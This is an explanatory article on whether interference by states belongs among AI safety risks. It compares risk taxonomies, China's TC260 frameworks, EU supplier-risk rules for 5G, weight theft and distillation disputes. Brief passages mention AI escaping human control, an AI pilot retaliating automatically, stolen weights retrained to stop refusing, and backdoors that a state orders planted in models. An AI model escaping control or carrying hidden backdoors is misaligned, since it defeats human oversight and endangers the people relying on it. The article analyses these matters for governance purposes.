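# Geopolitical interference as a category of AI safety risk

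## How AI safety classifies risks, and where geopolitics appears

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems cause harm and what developers, users and governments can do to prevent it. AI governance is the institutional part of that work and consists of laws, technical standards, company commitments and agreements between countries. Both rely heavily on lists of risks. A regulator or standards body lists what could go wrong, groups the risks, and decides how to measure each group and who must deal with it. A danger missing from the list is usually not measured or assigned to anyone.

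Most of these lists sort risks by what an AI system does wrong, such as inventing facts or misreading a road, or by what people do with it, such as fraud or a cyberattack. The conduct of states fits neither description well. If a government forbids its firms to sell AI chips to another country, no system has malfunctioned and nobody has misused one, but companies abroad may be left running older equipment that no supplier will repair. If two governments each fear that the other will build powerful AI first, both may skip tests they would have run without a rival. Some classifications treat such conduct as a category of AI risk, some as a cause of the risks already listed, and some as foreign policy that falls outside AI safety.

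### The basic terms

A *harm* is damage that someone suffers, such as a death, a theft, or a hospital's loss of its records. A *risk* is the possibility of a harm, which assessors usually describe by how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A *risk factor* is a condition that makes a harm more likely or worse but is not itself the harm. For example, ice on a road is a risk factor for collisions. Geopolitics is difficult to classify largely because rivalry between states seems to be both a danger in its own right and a risk factor for other harms.

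A *technical risk* is one whose size an evaluator can estimate mainly by testing an AI system and its safeguards. For example, testers can estimate the risk that a chatbot will explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen by asking it repeatedly, disguising the request in different ways, and counting how often it answers. A *structural risk* arises from the incentives and relations among actors, even when each of them is competent and well-intentioned. The usual example is *race dynamics*, the pressure on competitors to give up safety measures to be first. Testing a single system would not reveal this pressure, because it comes from the relations among the firms or governments that build the systems.

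A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output, so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. A frontier model can also be open-weight. Publishing the parameters has political consequences because the publisher cannot recall the copies, whereas a company that serves a closed model from its own data centres can cut off a customer, or a whole country, overnight.

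*Geopolitical interference* has no settled meaning in AI safety and is not an established category in the field's classifications. The phrase can have two senses, and it is easy to shift from one to the other within an argument. In the strict sense, it is a deliberate act by a state, directly or through a firm, on another country's development, supply or use of AI. An export ban on chips is one example, and a secret order to a company to build a hidden access route into a model it sells abroad would be another. The broad sense also includes conditions between states, such as rivalry or dependence, that make AI less safe without anyone intending it. The broad sense is easier to apply and harder to refute because, unlike the strict sense, it does not require anyone to name a state or an act.

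States also use AI against each other for propaganda, espionage and war, for example by spreading AI-generated fake videos before a foreign election. Most classifications already cover this as misuse of AI by a state. Interference in the strict sense targets AI itself, meaning the chips, models, training data or services that another country relies on. One operation can be both misuse and interference, as when an intelligence service poisons the training data of a foreign model so that the model misleads its users.

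### Accidents, misuse and structure

The vocabulary for discussing causes of this sort comes largely from two political scientists. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that analysts had come to divide AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly when people intend harm, as with deepfakes for political disruption or drones that serve as mobile improvised bombs. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, such as when a self-driving car misinterprets its surroundings and crashes. People worried about misuse discussed restrictions on access and reviews before publication, while people worried about accidents worked on making systems easier to interpret and less prone to catastrophic failure.

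Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both halves cover only the last step before the harm, either a person misusing the technology or a system misbehaving. Their example is the European railway network of 1914. On one prominent reading, its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn a crisis among largely defensive powers into a general war. They acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. But if this reading is even partly right, a technology contributed to enormous harm even though it worked as intended and nobody misused it.

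Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a third perspective, which they called structural. A thought experiment about changing one agent's behaviour distinguishes it from the other two. If taking away a criminal's access or making an engineer more careful would remove most of the danger, it makes sense to focus on that person. If the danger would stay about the same because someone else in the same position would do the same thing, the cause lies in the situation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope is so steep can be more useful than asking what set the snow off.

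AI is shaped by its surroundings and can also change them, including the conditions under which states deal with one another. Nuclear deterrence, for example, depends on second-strike capability, the assurance that a country could still retaliate after absorbing an attack. If AI improved the tracking of submarines and mobile missiles enough to threaten that assurance, even a defensively minded government might feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. The resulting war could be fought without any AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this scenario is.

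Structure can also make AI itself more dangerous. Their example is a self-driving Uber car that killed a person in early 2018. Investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Different pressures on the engineers might have prevented the death, but better sensors would not have.

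Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought such pressures were harder to deal with between countries, where nobody has the authority that legislatures, agencies and courts have within a country to make rules and assign liability. They quote Bob Work, an American defence official, who knew the accident risks but expected the United States to pursue autonomous weapons if adversaries did and gained an advantage from machine speed. This reasoning can hold without malice on either side, and it counts as interference only in the broad sense.

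People soon began to treat the structural perspective as a category and to ask what share of AI risk was structural. Jess Whittlestone and a co-author responded on the Effective Altruism Forum with clarifications that drew on Zwetsloot's talks. They described structural factors as incentives that make even competent and well-intentioned actors more likely to do something harmful. Taking a structural perspective on a risk means examining how such factors cause or influence it, and one can do that for any risk, including accidents and misuse. The question "what proportion of AI risk is structural?" therefore has no good answer. One can instead ask how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much a change in incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. They allowed that someone could define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important,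 provided that the definition is explicit and the person defining it accepts vague boundaries.

A commenter on their post objected that the Uber crash was hardly an accident, since the engineers must have realised that their change would make the car less safe and made it anyway. Whittlestone's co-author largely agreed, and later concluded that the whole scheme mostly adds confusing abstraction, because things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often in combination, and it is unclear what it would mean for a risk to be "mostly" one of them. This counts against adding geopolitics as another category beside accidents and misuse, since the existing categories overlap so much that a new one will too.

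This does not settle the matter, though, because interference in the strict sense does not fully fit any of the three descriptions. An export ban, for example, is not an accident, and it is not misuse as Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe it, since the government is withholding AI technology rather than using it. Nor is it purely structural, because a different decision by the government would remove the immediate harm. Someone looking for structural causes will often find rivalry behind the decision, but the government still acted intentionally. Conditions such as rivalry, by contrast, are already covered by the structural perspective, so the case for giving them a new heading looks weaker.

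### International and European lists

The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, is the nearest thing to a common reference work on AI risk. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. That edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups: malicious use (criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons), malfunctions (unreliable systems and loss of human control), and systemic risks (effects on the labour market and on human autonomy). None of the headings mentions rivalry between states, export controls or dependence on foreign suppliers.

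State conduct does appear within the risk groups. Bengio and colleagues report that groups associated with states are using AI tools in cyber operations, and they classify this as malicious use, where AI is the instrument. They also report that more than half of the population uses AI in some countries, while the share probably remains below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They include this uneven adoption among the year's developments, not as a risk. In a foreword, India's minister Ashwini Vaishnaw mentions concentration of power among the impacts that the edition reviews, although no risk heading has that name.

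The first edition, which Bengio's team published in January 2025, came closer to the subject. Its section on systemic risks covered the global divide in AI research and development, as well as market concentration and single points of failure. It argued that a few Western countries and China carry out most of the research, so much of the world could become dependent on them. It also argued that a few companies dominate the market, and that if hospitals, banks and other critical services all rely on the same handful of systems, one flaw could disrupt them simultaneously. It treated competition between companies and between countries as a pressure that leads both to neglect risk management. All of this belongs to the broad sense, because dependence and concentration are conditions, and the failure the edition described was a bug or a vulnerability with no foreign government behind it.

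Both headings had gone by 2026, which reflected a narrower scope rather than a finding that the problems had shrunk. Bengio and colleagues explain that after consultation they limited the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement other bodies such as a new scientific panel at the United Nations. They give bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what they left out. A criterion based on what the most capable models can newly do excludes relations between countries almost by definition, however important they are.

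European law applies a similar criterion with more force. The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, with a significant effect on the EU market. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice to help providers of such models comply. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory with a model of this class to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but a foreign government's order to suspend a service would fit this category poorly, because the danger would come from the order and would be much the same for a weak model as for a strong one. The term "systemic" therefore does little to make geopolitics part of the classification.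 The Commission uses it for what powerful models can do at scale, rather than for wide social effects, as the International AI Safety Report does.

Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT collected other people's classifications. The first version of their AI Risk Repository, from 2024, took more than 700 risks from 43 documents and sorted them into seven domains with 23 subdomains. Two subdomains, both under socioeconomic and environmental harms, are relevant to relations between states. "Competitive dynamics" covers developers or state-like actors racing for strategic or economic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. "Power centralisation" covers the concentration of power and resources among those who own or have access to powerful AI. The repository lists race dynamics as a risk, while the International AI Safety Report of 2025 treated much the same thing as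 an obstacle to managing risks.

Slattery and colleagues also coded each risk by cause: whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. A chip embargo and a teenager's deepfake would both count as intentional acts by a human. The coding does not distinguish states from private individuals. This distinction matters most for geopolitics, because a government can change the law, compel its companies to cooperate and protect itself from prosecution.

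### A taxonomy with a geopolitical heading

One classification does give geopolitics a top-level category. Arda's *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) aims to identify the risks that AI poses for domestic and international politics, mainly in liberal democracies, and to assess how well the AI Act addresses them. It divides 12 risks equally among four categories: "Geopolitical Pressures"; malicious usage; environmental, social and ethical risks; and violations of privacy and trust.

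The geopolitical category contains an AI arms race, autonomous weapons and a "technopolar world". Arda takes the last phrase from the head of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy. It describes an order in which the companies that build AI become geopolitical actors and governments lose power to them. In Arda's account, the arms race and the weapons reinforce each other, since competition speeds up military adoption and hurried adoption makes the weapons less robust. Arda illustrates the danger with a 2023 incident in which Russian jets forced down an American surveillance drone. Human operators watched from a control room and did not retaliate, but an AI pilot might have classified the harassment as a significant attack and responded automatically.

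Arda describes this category as capturing how AI can destabilise the international system. Most of it therefore concerns how AI affects states, whereas geopolitical interference concerns how states affect AI. This makes the category only a partial precedent. Only the arms race includes interference, in the broad sense, when competition makes the weapons less reliable. A cut in chip supplies or a compelled backdoor would not clearly fit any of the 12 risks.

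Arda acknowledges that the categories are not sharply separated. One of the paper's sources defines malicious use as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and Arda concedes that this definition could include the geopolitical risks. Arda keeps a separate geopolitical category so that one category focuses on bad actors and the other on great powers. Some state conduct still falls under other categories, such as disinformation in elections under malicious usage and surveillance by authoritarian governments under privacy and trust. Arda also uses the taxonomy to assess the law, and criticises the AI Act for exempting systems that developers design exclusively for military purposes, which leaves much of the geopolitical category outside the Act.

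Arda's survey of earlier work also shows that researchers classify competition differently. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside made "AI race" one of four main sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use and rogue AI. In Clare's model, published in early 2024, competition is not a separate category. Competitive pressures are present at every stage, from training to social diffusion, and make that stage's risks more likely. Writing for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas grouped miscalculation, escalation and proliferation as global security risks, separate from technological ones. These authors largely agree that competition is dangerous, but they disagree about whether it is a risk in its own right or a factor that amplifies other risks.

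### Export restrictions in China's frameworks

The clearest official example of a classification that includes interference in the strict sense comes from China. In September 2024, a Chinese standards body, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), issued the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, which classifies AI risks and provides matching countermeasures and guidelines. It divides the risks into two families. "Inherent" risks come from models and algorithms, data, and AI systems. Application risks arise in cyberspace, the physical world, people's beliefs, and ethics. Most entries would fit in any Western list: opaque reasoning, bias, hallucination, poisoned training data, leaks, cyberattacks, help for people who want to build weapons of mass destruction, and AI that escapes human control.

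In clause 3.1.3(c), TC260 listed "risks of supply chain security" among the inherent risks of AI systems. The committee noted that the AI industry relies on a highly globalised supply chain and warned that "certain countries may use unilateral coercive measures, such as technology barriers and export restrictions". It said such measures create obstacles to development and maliciously disrupt the global supply chain, with a significant risk that supplies of chips, software and tools will be cut off. The clause names no country, but the obvious candidate is the United States, which has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022.

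The wording meets every condition of the strict sense because it describes a state deliberately targeting another country's AI supply. It also involves two ideas that apply well beyond China. *Leverage* is the power to harm others by withholding, altering or attaching conditions to something they depend on. *Exposure* is how much a country or organisation would lose if an AI supplier failed it or was turned against it. TC260 was describing foreign leverage and Chinese exposure, and it counted the combination as an AI safety risk.

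The clause is oddly placed. TC260 attributes AI risks to inherent technical flaws and to misuse, abuse and malicious use, and an export restriction is none of these. The neighbouring clauses deal with software defects and backdoors and with the security of computing infrastructure. A foreign trade measure belongs with them only if "AI system" includes everything the system needs to exist. Under the technical countermeasure, developers should consider the security of their chips, software, tools and data sources, track vulnerabilities in them and repair these promptly. That is sound practice against faulty components, but it does nothing about components that a foreign government has forbidden anyone to ship.

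A harder problem with calling the item a safety risk is that TC260's clause describes damage to development. Slower development is an economic and strategic loss, but it does not by itself make any AI system less safe. There could be a link to safety, because a developer without access to current tools may miss security updates, and a developer short of chips may spend less of its computing power on testing. TC260 does not argue for either link in the clause. Without such a link, the item is a national grievance, possibly a justified one, presented as a safety risk.

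The same document treats export controls as a safeguard. Among the measures against data risks, TC260 required anyone who provides AI models and algorithms abroad to comply with export control requirements, presumably China's own. The document therefore treats a restriction on outgoing technology as good governance, but another country's restriction on incoming technology as malicious disruption. Other governments make the same self-serving distinction, but a classification that aims at international agreement would have to apply one test to both. Other states' conduct also appears elsewhere in the list. A clause on cognitive warfare covers AI-made propaganda that interferes in other countries' internal affairs, which is the use of AI as an instrument. An ethical clause mentions a widening "intelligence divide" among regions, which belongs to the broad sense.

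Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European standards office in China, the committee kept the overall structure of the first version and added detail. It also added a scheme for grading risks and a third family, derivative risks, which covers wider effects such as job losses, energy demand and threats to education. (Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says version 1.0 already had three families, but the text of version 1.0 has two.) Neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, discusses the export-restriction item. Version 2.0 most likely kept it, since it reappears in version 3.0, but this inference is weaker evidence than the wording of the clause in version 1.0.

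The committee released the third version on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the country's annual cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) focuses on automated cyberattacks, the spread of digital risks into the physical world, and AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control. It does not mention foreign restrictions, but the classification does. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean column, reports that clause 2.1.4(c) covers supply cut-offs caused by some countries' export controls and still counts them among the inherent risks. The column adds that an appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. The columnist concludes that Washington and Beijing arrive at negotiations with different definitions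 of the threat. This is only partly true, because by the column's own account the Chinese list includes the catastrophic risks that concern American legislators and adds others. The two definitions therefore overlap on exactly the risks that tests can measure.

The weight the export clause deserves depends on whom the committee was addressing. Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, reasoned that version 2.0 as a whole should be read mainly as diplomacy if it was meant for foreign readers, but is more likely to show what officials really think if it was meant for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and companies. They judged its audience to be primarily domestic, because the committee had released it at a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations a week later, and because the first version had already led to Chinese technical standards.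 The framework is not binding, and Sheehan and Singer could not tell how the Communist Party ranks the nearly thirty risks in it. Version 3.0 also had a diplomatic use. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson cited it the day after its release while calling for global governance, when Xi Jinping was expected to visit Washington within weeks.

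Separate evidence suggests that the concern is more than a phrase for foreign readers. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises a Chinese policy magazine article in which Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, listed six risks of AI. The fourth is a monopoly in AI that unbalances technological development. Chen accused unnamed countries of using entity lists (registers of foreign organisations to which firms may not freely sell), technology controls, dominance over industry standards and closed-source ecosystems to keep others from advanced equipment. Including closed-source ecosystems stretches the idea of interference, because a company may keep its model closed for ordinary commercial reasons, and this becomes an act of state only if a government requires or arranges it. The other five risks are deepfakes, automated hacking, leaks of secrets, social disruption and military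 AI. On leaks, Chen complained that Chinese users enter sensitive data into foreign AI products, and Western officials voice the same worry about Chinese ones.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) leaves geopolitics out of its risk groups. It separates inherent technological risks from risks in application, and places supply chain vulnerabilities among the latter. It discusses export controls and "technological blockades" afterwards, as measures some countries use to pursue strategic advantage while AI incidents accumulate, and as part of the situation that makes global governance difficult. This arrangement is tidier than TC260's for anyone who wants to keep "inherent" for properties of the technology, but it gives the export measures no category and therefore no countermeasure.

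### The placements compared

In the table below, a category is a top-level heading, a sub-item is an entry beneath one, and a cause is something that makes listed risks more likely but is not itself listed. The strict sense appears only in the Chinese frameworks, whose authors are subject to the measure they describe. The other classifications include geopolitics in the broad sense or omit it.

| Document | Where geopolitics appears | Status | Sense of interference |
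|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | Competition between states, as part of the structure around AI | Cause | Broad |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Research divide and market concentration under systemic risks; competition between countries as a pressure against risk management | Sub-item and cause | Broad |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 (Bengio and colleagues) | No risk heading; state-associated hackers come under malicious use | Absent as a risk heading | None |
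| MIT AI Risk Repository, 2024 | Competitive dynamics and power centralisation, under socioeconomic and environmental harms | Sub-item | Broad |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Not among the four specified systemic risks | Absent | None |
| Arda, 2024 | "Geopolitical Pressures": arms race, autonomous weapons, technopolar world | Category | Broad in part; mostly the effect of AI on states |
| TC260, version 1.0, 2024 | Export restrictions by "certain countries", under inherent risks | Sub-item | Strict |
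| TC260, version 2.0, 2025 | Probably the same item, judging by versions 1.0 and 3.0 | Sub-item (inferred) | Strict |
| TC260, version 3.0, 2026 | Supply cut-offs from export controls, under inherent risks, according to OhmyNews | Sub-item | Strict |

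## Deliberate interference by states

European governments treat interference by a foreign state as a security risk in telecommunications, much as the Chinese frameworks do in AI. Since 2019 they have judged suppliers of mobile network equipment partly by how likely a foreign state is to interfere through them. They have had to decide what evidence justifies restricting a supplier, which restrictions to impose, and whether to name countries. These decisions are the closest official precedent for treating interference as a risk in AI.

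### The boundaries of the strict sense

In the strict sense, geopolitical interference requires a state to act with the intention of affecting AI in another country. The state can act through a ministry, an army or an intelligence service, or through a company that it orders, pays or pressures. It may withhold the other country's AI or the inputs to it, take them, secretly alter them or destroy them. A company that copies a foreign rival for its own profit does not count, even if its government is pleased with the result.

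Purpose separates interference from ordinary trade policy. A general tariff on electronics makes AI servers more expensive, but only incidentally. An export control that a government designs to slow another country's AI development is interference, even if it is lawful or justified. The distinction is hard to apply because governments often have several purposes and do not always state them honestly. A government that restricts what its own hospitals or phone networks may buy is deciding how technology is used at home, which is not interference in this sense, although a foreign supplier loses sales.

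Espionage becomes interference when it goes beyond gathering information and changes which AI systems exist, who controls them or how they behave. An agent who reads a laboratory's emails to learn its release plans is only spying, but copying the weights (the trained parameters) of its best model is interference, because a second government then controls a working system and can remove its safeguards. Some cases remain unclear, such as the theft of chip designs that help a rival only years later.

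Regulation normally consists of published rules for a state's own market, and foreign firms can comply or leave that market. The EU's AI Act affects American and Chinese developers in this way. A law that lets a government secretly order a company to hand over foreign customers' data, or to alter the model they use, is different because it affects customers in other countries. Using this power would be interference, while having it only makes interference more likely. Most of the European work concerns how likely such interference is.

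In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice treated coercion as the essence of unlawful intervention. Many acts that count as interference in the strict sense would not be coercive, so calling an act interference does not settle whether it is illegal or unwise.

### How the EU assesses 5G suppliers

In March 2019 the European Commission asked every member state to assess the risks to its own 5G networks. The member states published a joint assessment in October. In January 2020 the NIS Cooperation Group published recommended countermeasures in *Cybersecurity of 5G networks* (2020), usually called the toolbox. The group consists of national authorities, the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

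The toolbox lists nine risks, including "state interference through 5G supply chain", misconfigured networks, poor product quality and organised crime. Dependency on a single supplier is a separate item on the list. European officials therefore distinguished a state's act from a condition that makes other failures worse, which is close to the distinction between the strict and broad senses.

To estimate the risk of interference, authorities draw up a *supplier risk profile*, a judgement of how far a foreign state could make a supplier act on its behalf. The 2019 assessment named four factors that make interference by a non-EU country more likely:

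- a strong link between the supplier and the government of that country;
- the country's laws, especially if they lack legislative or democratic checks, or if the country has no security or data protection agreement with the EU;
- the supplier's ownership;
- the country's ability to exert any form of pressure, including through the place where the supplier makes its equipment.

The EU's version of the profile also includes the supplier's ability to keep delivering and the quality of its products and security practices. The NIS Cooperation Group advised authorities to add national information, such as threat assessments from their security services. A company can do badly on all four political factors without having done anything wrong, because those factors describe a government's opportunity and power.

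Authorities consider a supplier's profile together with the sensitivity of each part of the network, and restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers where the consequences would be worst. The toolbox gives the core network, network management and the access network as examples of these key assets. The same supplier might still be acceptable elsewhere.

The group linked only three of the toolbox's 11 technical measures to state interference: strict access controls, secure network management and monitoring from centres inside the country or the EU, and checks on the integrity of software updates. It did not link the certification of network components to this risk. A likely reason is that a certifier examines a product as it is today, while a government could press the supplier to change a later update. The group concluded that technical measures alone could not deal with interference, so it relied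 on audits, stronger powers for regulators, supplier restrictions, and limits on outsourced operations and suppliers' remote support. Using several vendors was its remedy for dependency.

### Uneven restrictions and the findings on Huawei and ZTE

The toolbox was voluntary. *Secure 5G networks* (2020), a set of questions and answers from the European Commission, describes 5G as a matter of national security and says that the approach relied on the commitment of member states and did not target any supplier or country. By July 2020 a few member states had restrictions based on risk profiles, and many others were preparing them. Sweden's telecoms regulator barred equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE that October, but Germany took until 2024 to reach an agreement with its operators on removing it from their core networks.

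By June 2023 ten of the EU's 27 member states had used their powers to restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of the 5G cybersecurity Toolbox* (2023). The Commission also named companies for the first time in this process, concluding that Huawei and ZTE posed "materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers" and that national decisions to exclude them were justified. For its own offices, the Commission decided to stop buying connectivity services that relied on the two companies' equipment.

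The Commission listed seven grounds: assessments by governments inside and outside the EU, laws on risky suppliers, a report by the European Court of Auditors, the likelihood of interference by a government without adequate legal or judicial constraints, the level of malicious cyber activity against EU institutions, possible disruption of the supply chain, and the two suppliers' large presence in European networks. None is a documented case of either company tampering with equipment for the Chinese government, and the Commission did not attribute the malicious activity to the suppliers' products. The grounds also overlap, since the Commission relied partly on national assessments and then declared the resulting national decisions justified. Some of these assessments came from intelligence services and some decisions were confidential, so outsiders cannot check how strong they are.

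Huawei rejected the finding in 2023, saying that the Commission had not made a verified, transparent and technical assessment of 5G networks and that singling out a company without a legal basis went against free trade. In Free Malaysia Today's *EU's plan to phase out high-risk tech draws fire from China's Huawei* (2026), a company spokesperson similarly objected to restrictions based on country of origin "rather than factual evidence and technical standards". The two sides are partly arguing about different questions, because even a faultless technical inspection would not show what a government could later make Huawei do. But a supplier has little chance of disproving the accusation if the absence of tampering can never count in its favour.

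### The revision of the Cybersecurity Act

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed making this voluntary approach legally binding. The European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2*, a summary of the proposal, describes a framework for 18 critical sectors and mandatory measures to remove high-risk suppliers from mobile networks. Free Malaysia Today reported that the critical areas include cloud services and semiconductors. The rules could therefore cover some of the infrastructure that AI runs on, although the proposal concerns IT suppliers in general.

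The supply chain provisions address "non-technical" risk. According to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026), this includes the likelihood that a third country will influence a supplier in ways that disrupt a service or place concealed vulnerabilities in a product. PV Tech's *EU's revised cybersecurity law targets 'high risk' suppliers* adds the removal of data for espionage or revenue. TechInformed's *EU Cybersecurity Act revamp aims to phase out high risk suppliers* quotes the Commission naming "undue foreign interference and critical dependencies" as the strategic risks, which again separates the state's interference from the underlying dependency.

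As the law firm CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism* explains, Article 100 of the original proposal would have let the Commission designate countries that raise cybersecurity concerns. The criteria included laws that require early reporting of software vulnerabilities, a lack of legal remedies, and hackers whom the state supports or tolerates. Suppliers with links to a designated country would generally have become high-risk suppliers under Article 104. Article 105 allowed an exception for a supplier that could clearly show that the country could not exert undue influence on it. Mobile operators would have had at most 36 months after publication of the supplier list to remove listed components from key parts of their networks.

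CMS warned that this would replace an objective question about a component's safety with a blanket judgement about a country. An Estonian dispute over Huawei equipment raised the same issue at the EU's Court of Justice. In March 2026 Advocate General Ćapeta, who advises the court, argued that authorities may not rely on general suspicion of a country or its suppliers, and must examine what the equipment does, where it is in the network, and how much the service depends on it. Her opinion does not bind the court, but it supports the toolbox's method of combining a supplier's profile with the sensitivity of the asset.

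Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States' Concerns Over EU Competence* reports that in May several member states asked whether the EU had the power to adopt such rules, since national security belongs to national governments. They also wanted a clearer method for identifying high-risk suppliers. According to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*, member states later proposed a more flexible deadline than 36 months. China took its objections to the World Trade Organization in June. The state-run Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026) reports that China called non-technical risks unreasonable and arbitrary factors.

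In late November 2026 the member states dropped the power to designate countries. They feared economic retaliation from Beijing, according to a Politico report cited in Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (2026). Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΕΕ* (2026) adds that China had threatened "necessary measures" and that the Netherlands had asked its partners to consider possible retaliation. Regulators would keep the power to ban or remove equipment from individual companies, and would examine, sector by sector, non-technical risks from outside the EU. Huawei could therefore still face restrictions, as Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) notes.

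The revision is not yet law. Parliament, which has an equal say with the member states, was still preparing its first-reading position in June, according to the legislative tracker BILL's *Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026). The reported reason for the change is a problem for any official assessment of interference. If a country has enough leverage to make others afraid to name it, the published assessment will understate the risk from that country, and will do so most for the countries with the most leverage.

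### From network equipment to AI models

The four factors in a supplier risk profile apply to AI with little change, and assessors can use them for any supplier's home country. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. American law can also compel technology companies to assist surveillance of foreigners abroad, and the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that American providers store overseas. Courts and a free press constrain the American government more than the Chinese one, which lowers an American supplier's risk under the EU's second factor. Some risk remains because a foreign hospital does not have the same rights in an American court as an American citizen.

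How a customer gets the model matters at least as much. A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, so a government that controls the supplier could read the traffic, change the model or cut off the customer. An open-weight model on the customer's own hardware gives the supplier none of these powers unless the surrounding software connects to the supplier, but anything the developer hid in the weights would still be there. An assessor would therefore need to judge the supplier, the delivery method and the use together. Using a foreign model to draft advertising copy is less risky than letting it change a power company's software.

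The European precedent is less useful as a guide to evidence, because officials there could inspect equipment and software updates, but nobody can yet read a large model's weights and reliably list everything it will do. Those officials also dealt mainly with interference by a supplier's own government. In AI, a state can also directly steal from or attack a foreign developer.

### Theft of model weights

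The weights of a frontier model are files, and anyone who copies them obtains the result of an enormous investment. The thief still needs suitable chips to run the model, but can train it to stop refusing requests and use it without the developer's monitoring. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, identified 38 ways of attacking weights and described five levels of security. They concluded that protecting weights against the most capable states would require far more investment.

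The best-documented case of AI theft for a foreign state's benefit is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, though not model weights, while building ties to Chinese technology companies. US economic espionage law requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government ordered it. The conviction therefore establishes a serious theft, but not interference in the strict sense.

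Model weights have also leaked without any state's involvement. In 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online after the company had shared them with selected researchers. By early 2026, no government had publicly documented a foreign state stealing a frontier model's weights. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, since a competent intelligence service would hide the theft and an embarrassed company might not announce it. Theft by a state remains possible, given states' known motives and long history of industrial espionage.

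### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over developers who query a competitor's model on a large scale and train on its answers, which leading American companies forbid in their terms of service. Distillation does not give these developers the model's weights, as theft would, and it reproduces only some of the model's abilities.

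OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose cheap reasoning model had just attracted worldwide attention. In February 2026 OpenAI repeated the accusation to a committee of the US House of Representatives. That month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The White House took up the complaint in April, when its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

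China's embassy in Washington rejected the White House's accusation as unjustified suppression of Chinese companies and said China takes intellectual property seriously. DeepSeek had given a narrower answer in 2025, when its researchers told peer reviewers of its *Nature* paper that their reasoning model had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. The researchers acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, which could include text written by other companies' AI.

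Outsiders have little means of checking the American companies' claims, because the companies hold the account records. The companies also compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic used its findings to argue for export controls on chips. Still, Anthropic's figures are specific, and several American developers have reported similar activity. The number of exchanges differs greatly between the accused companies. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, so its evidence does not show that copying Claude explains DeepSeek's success.

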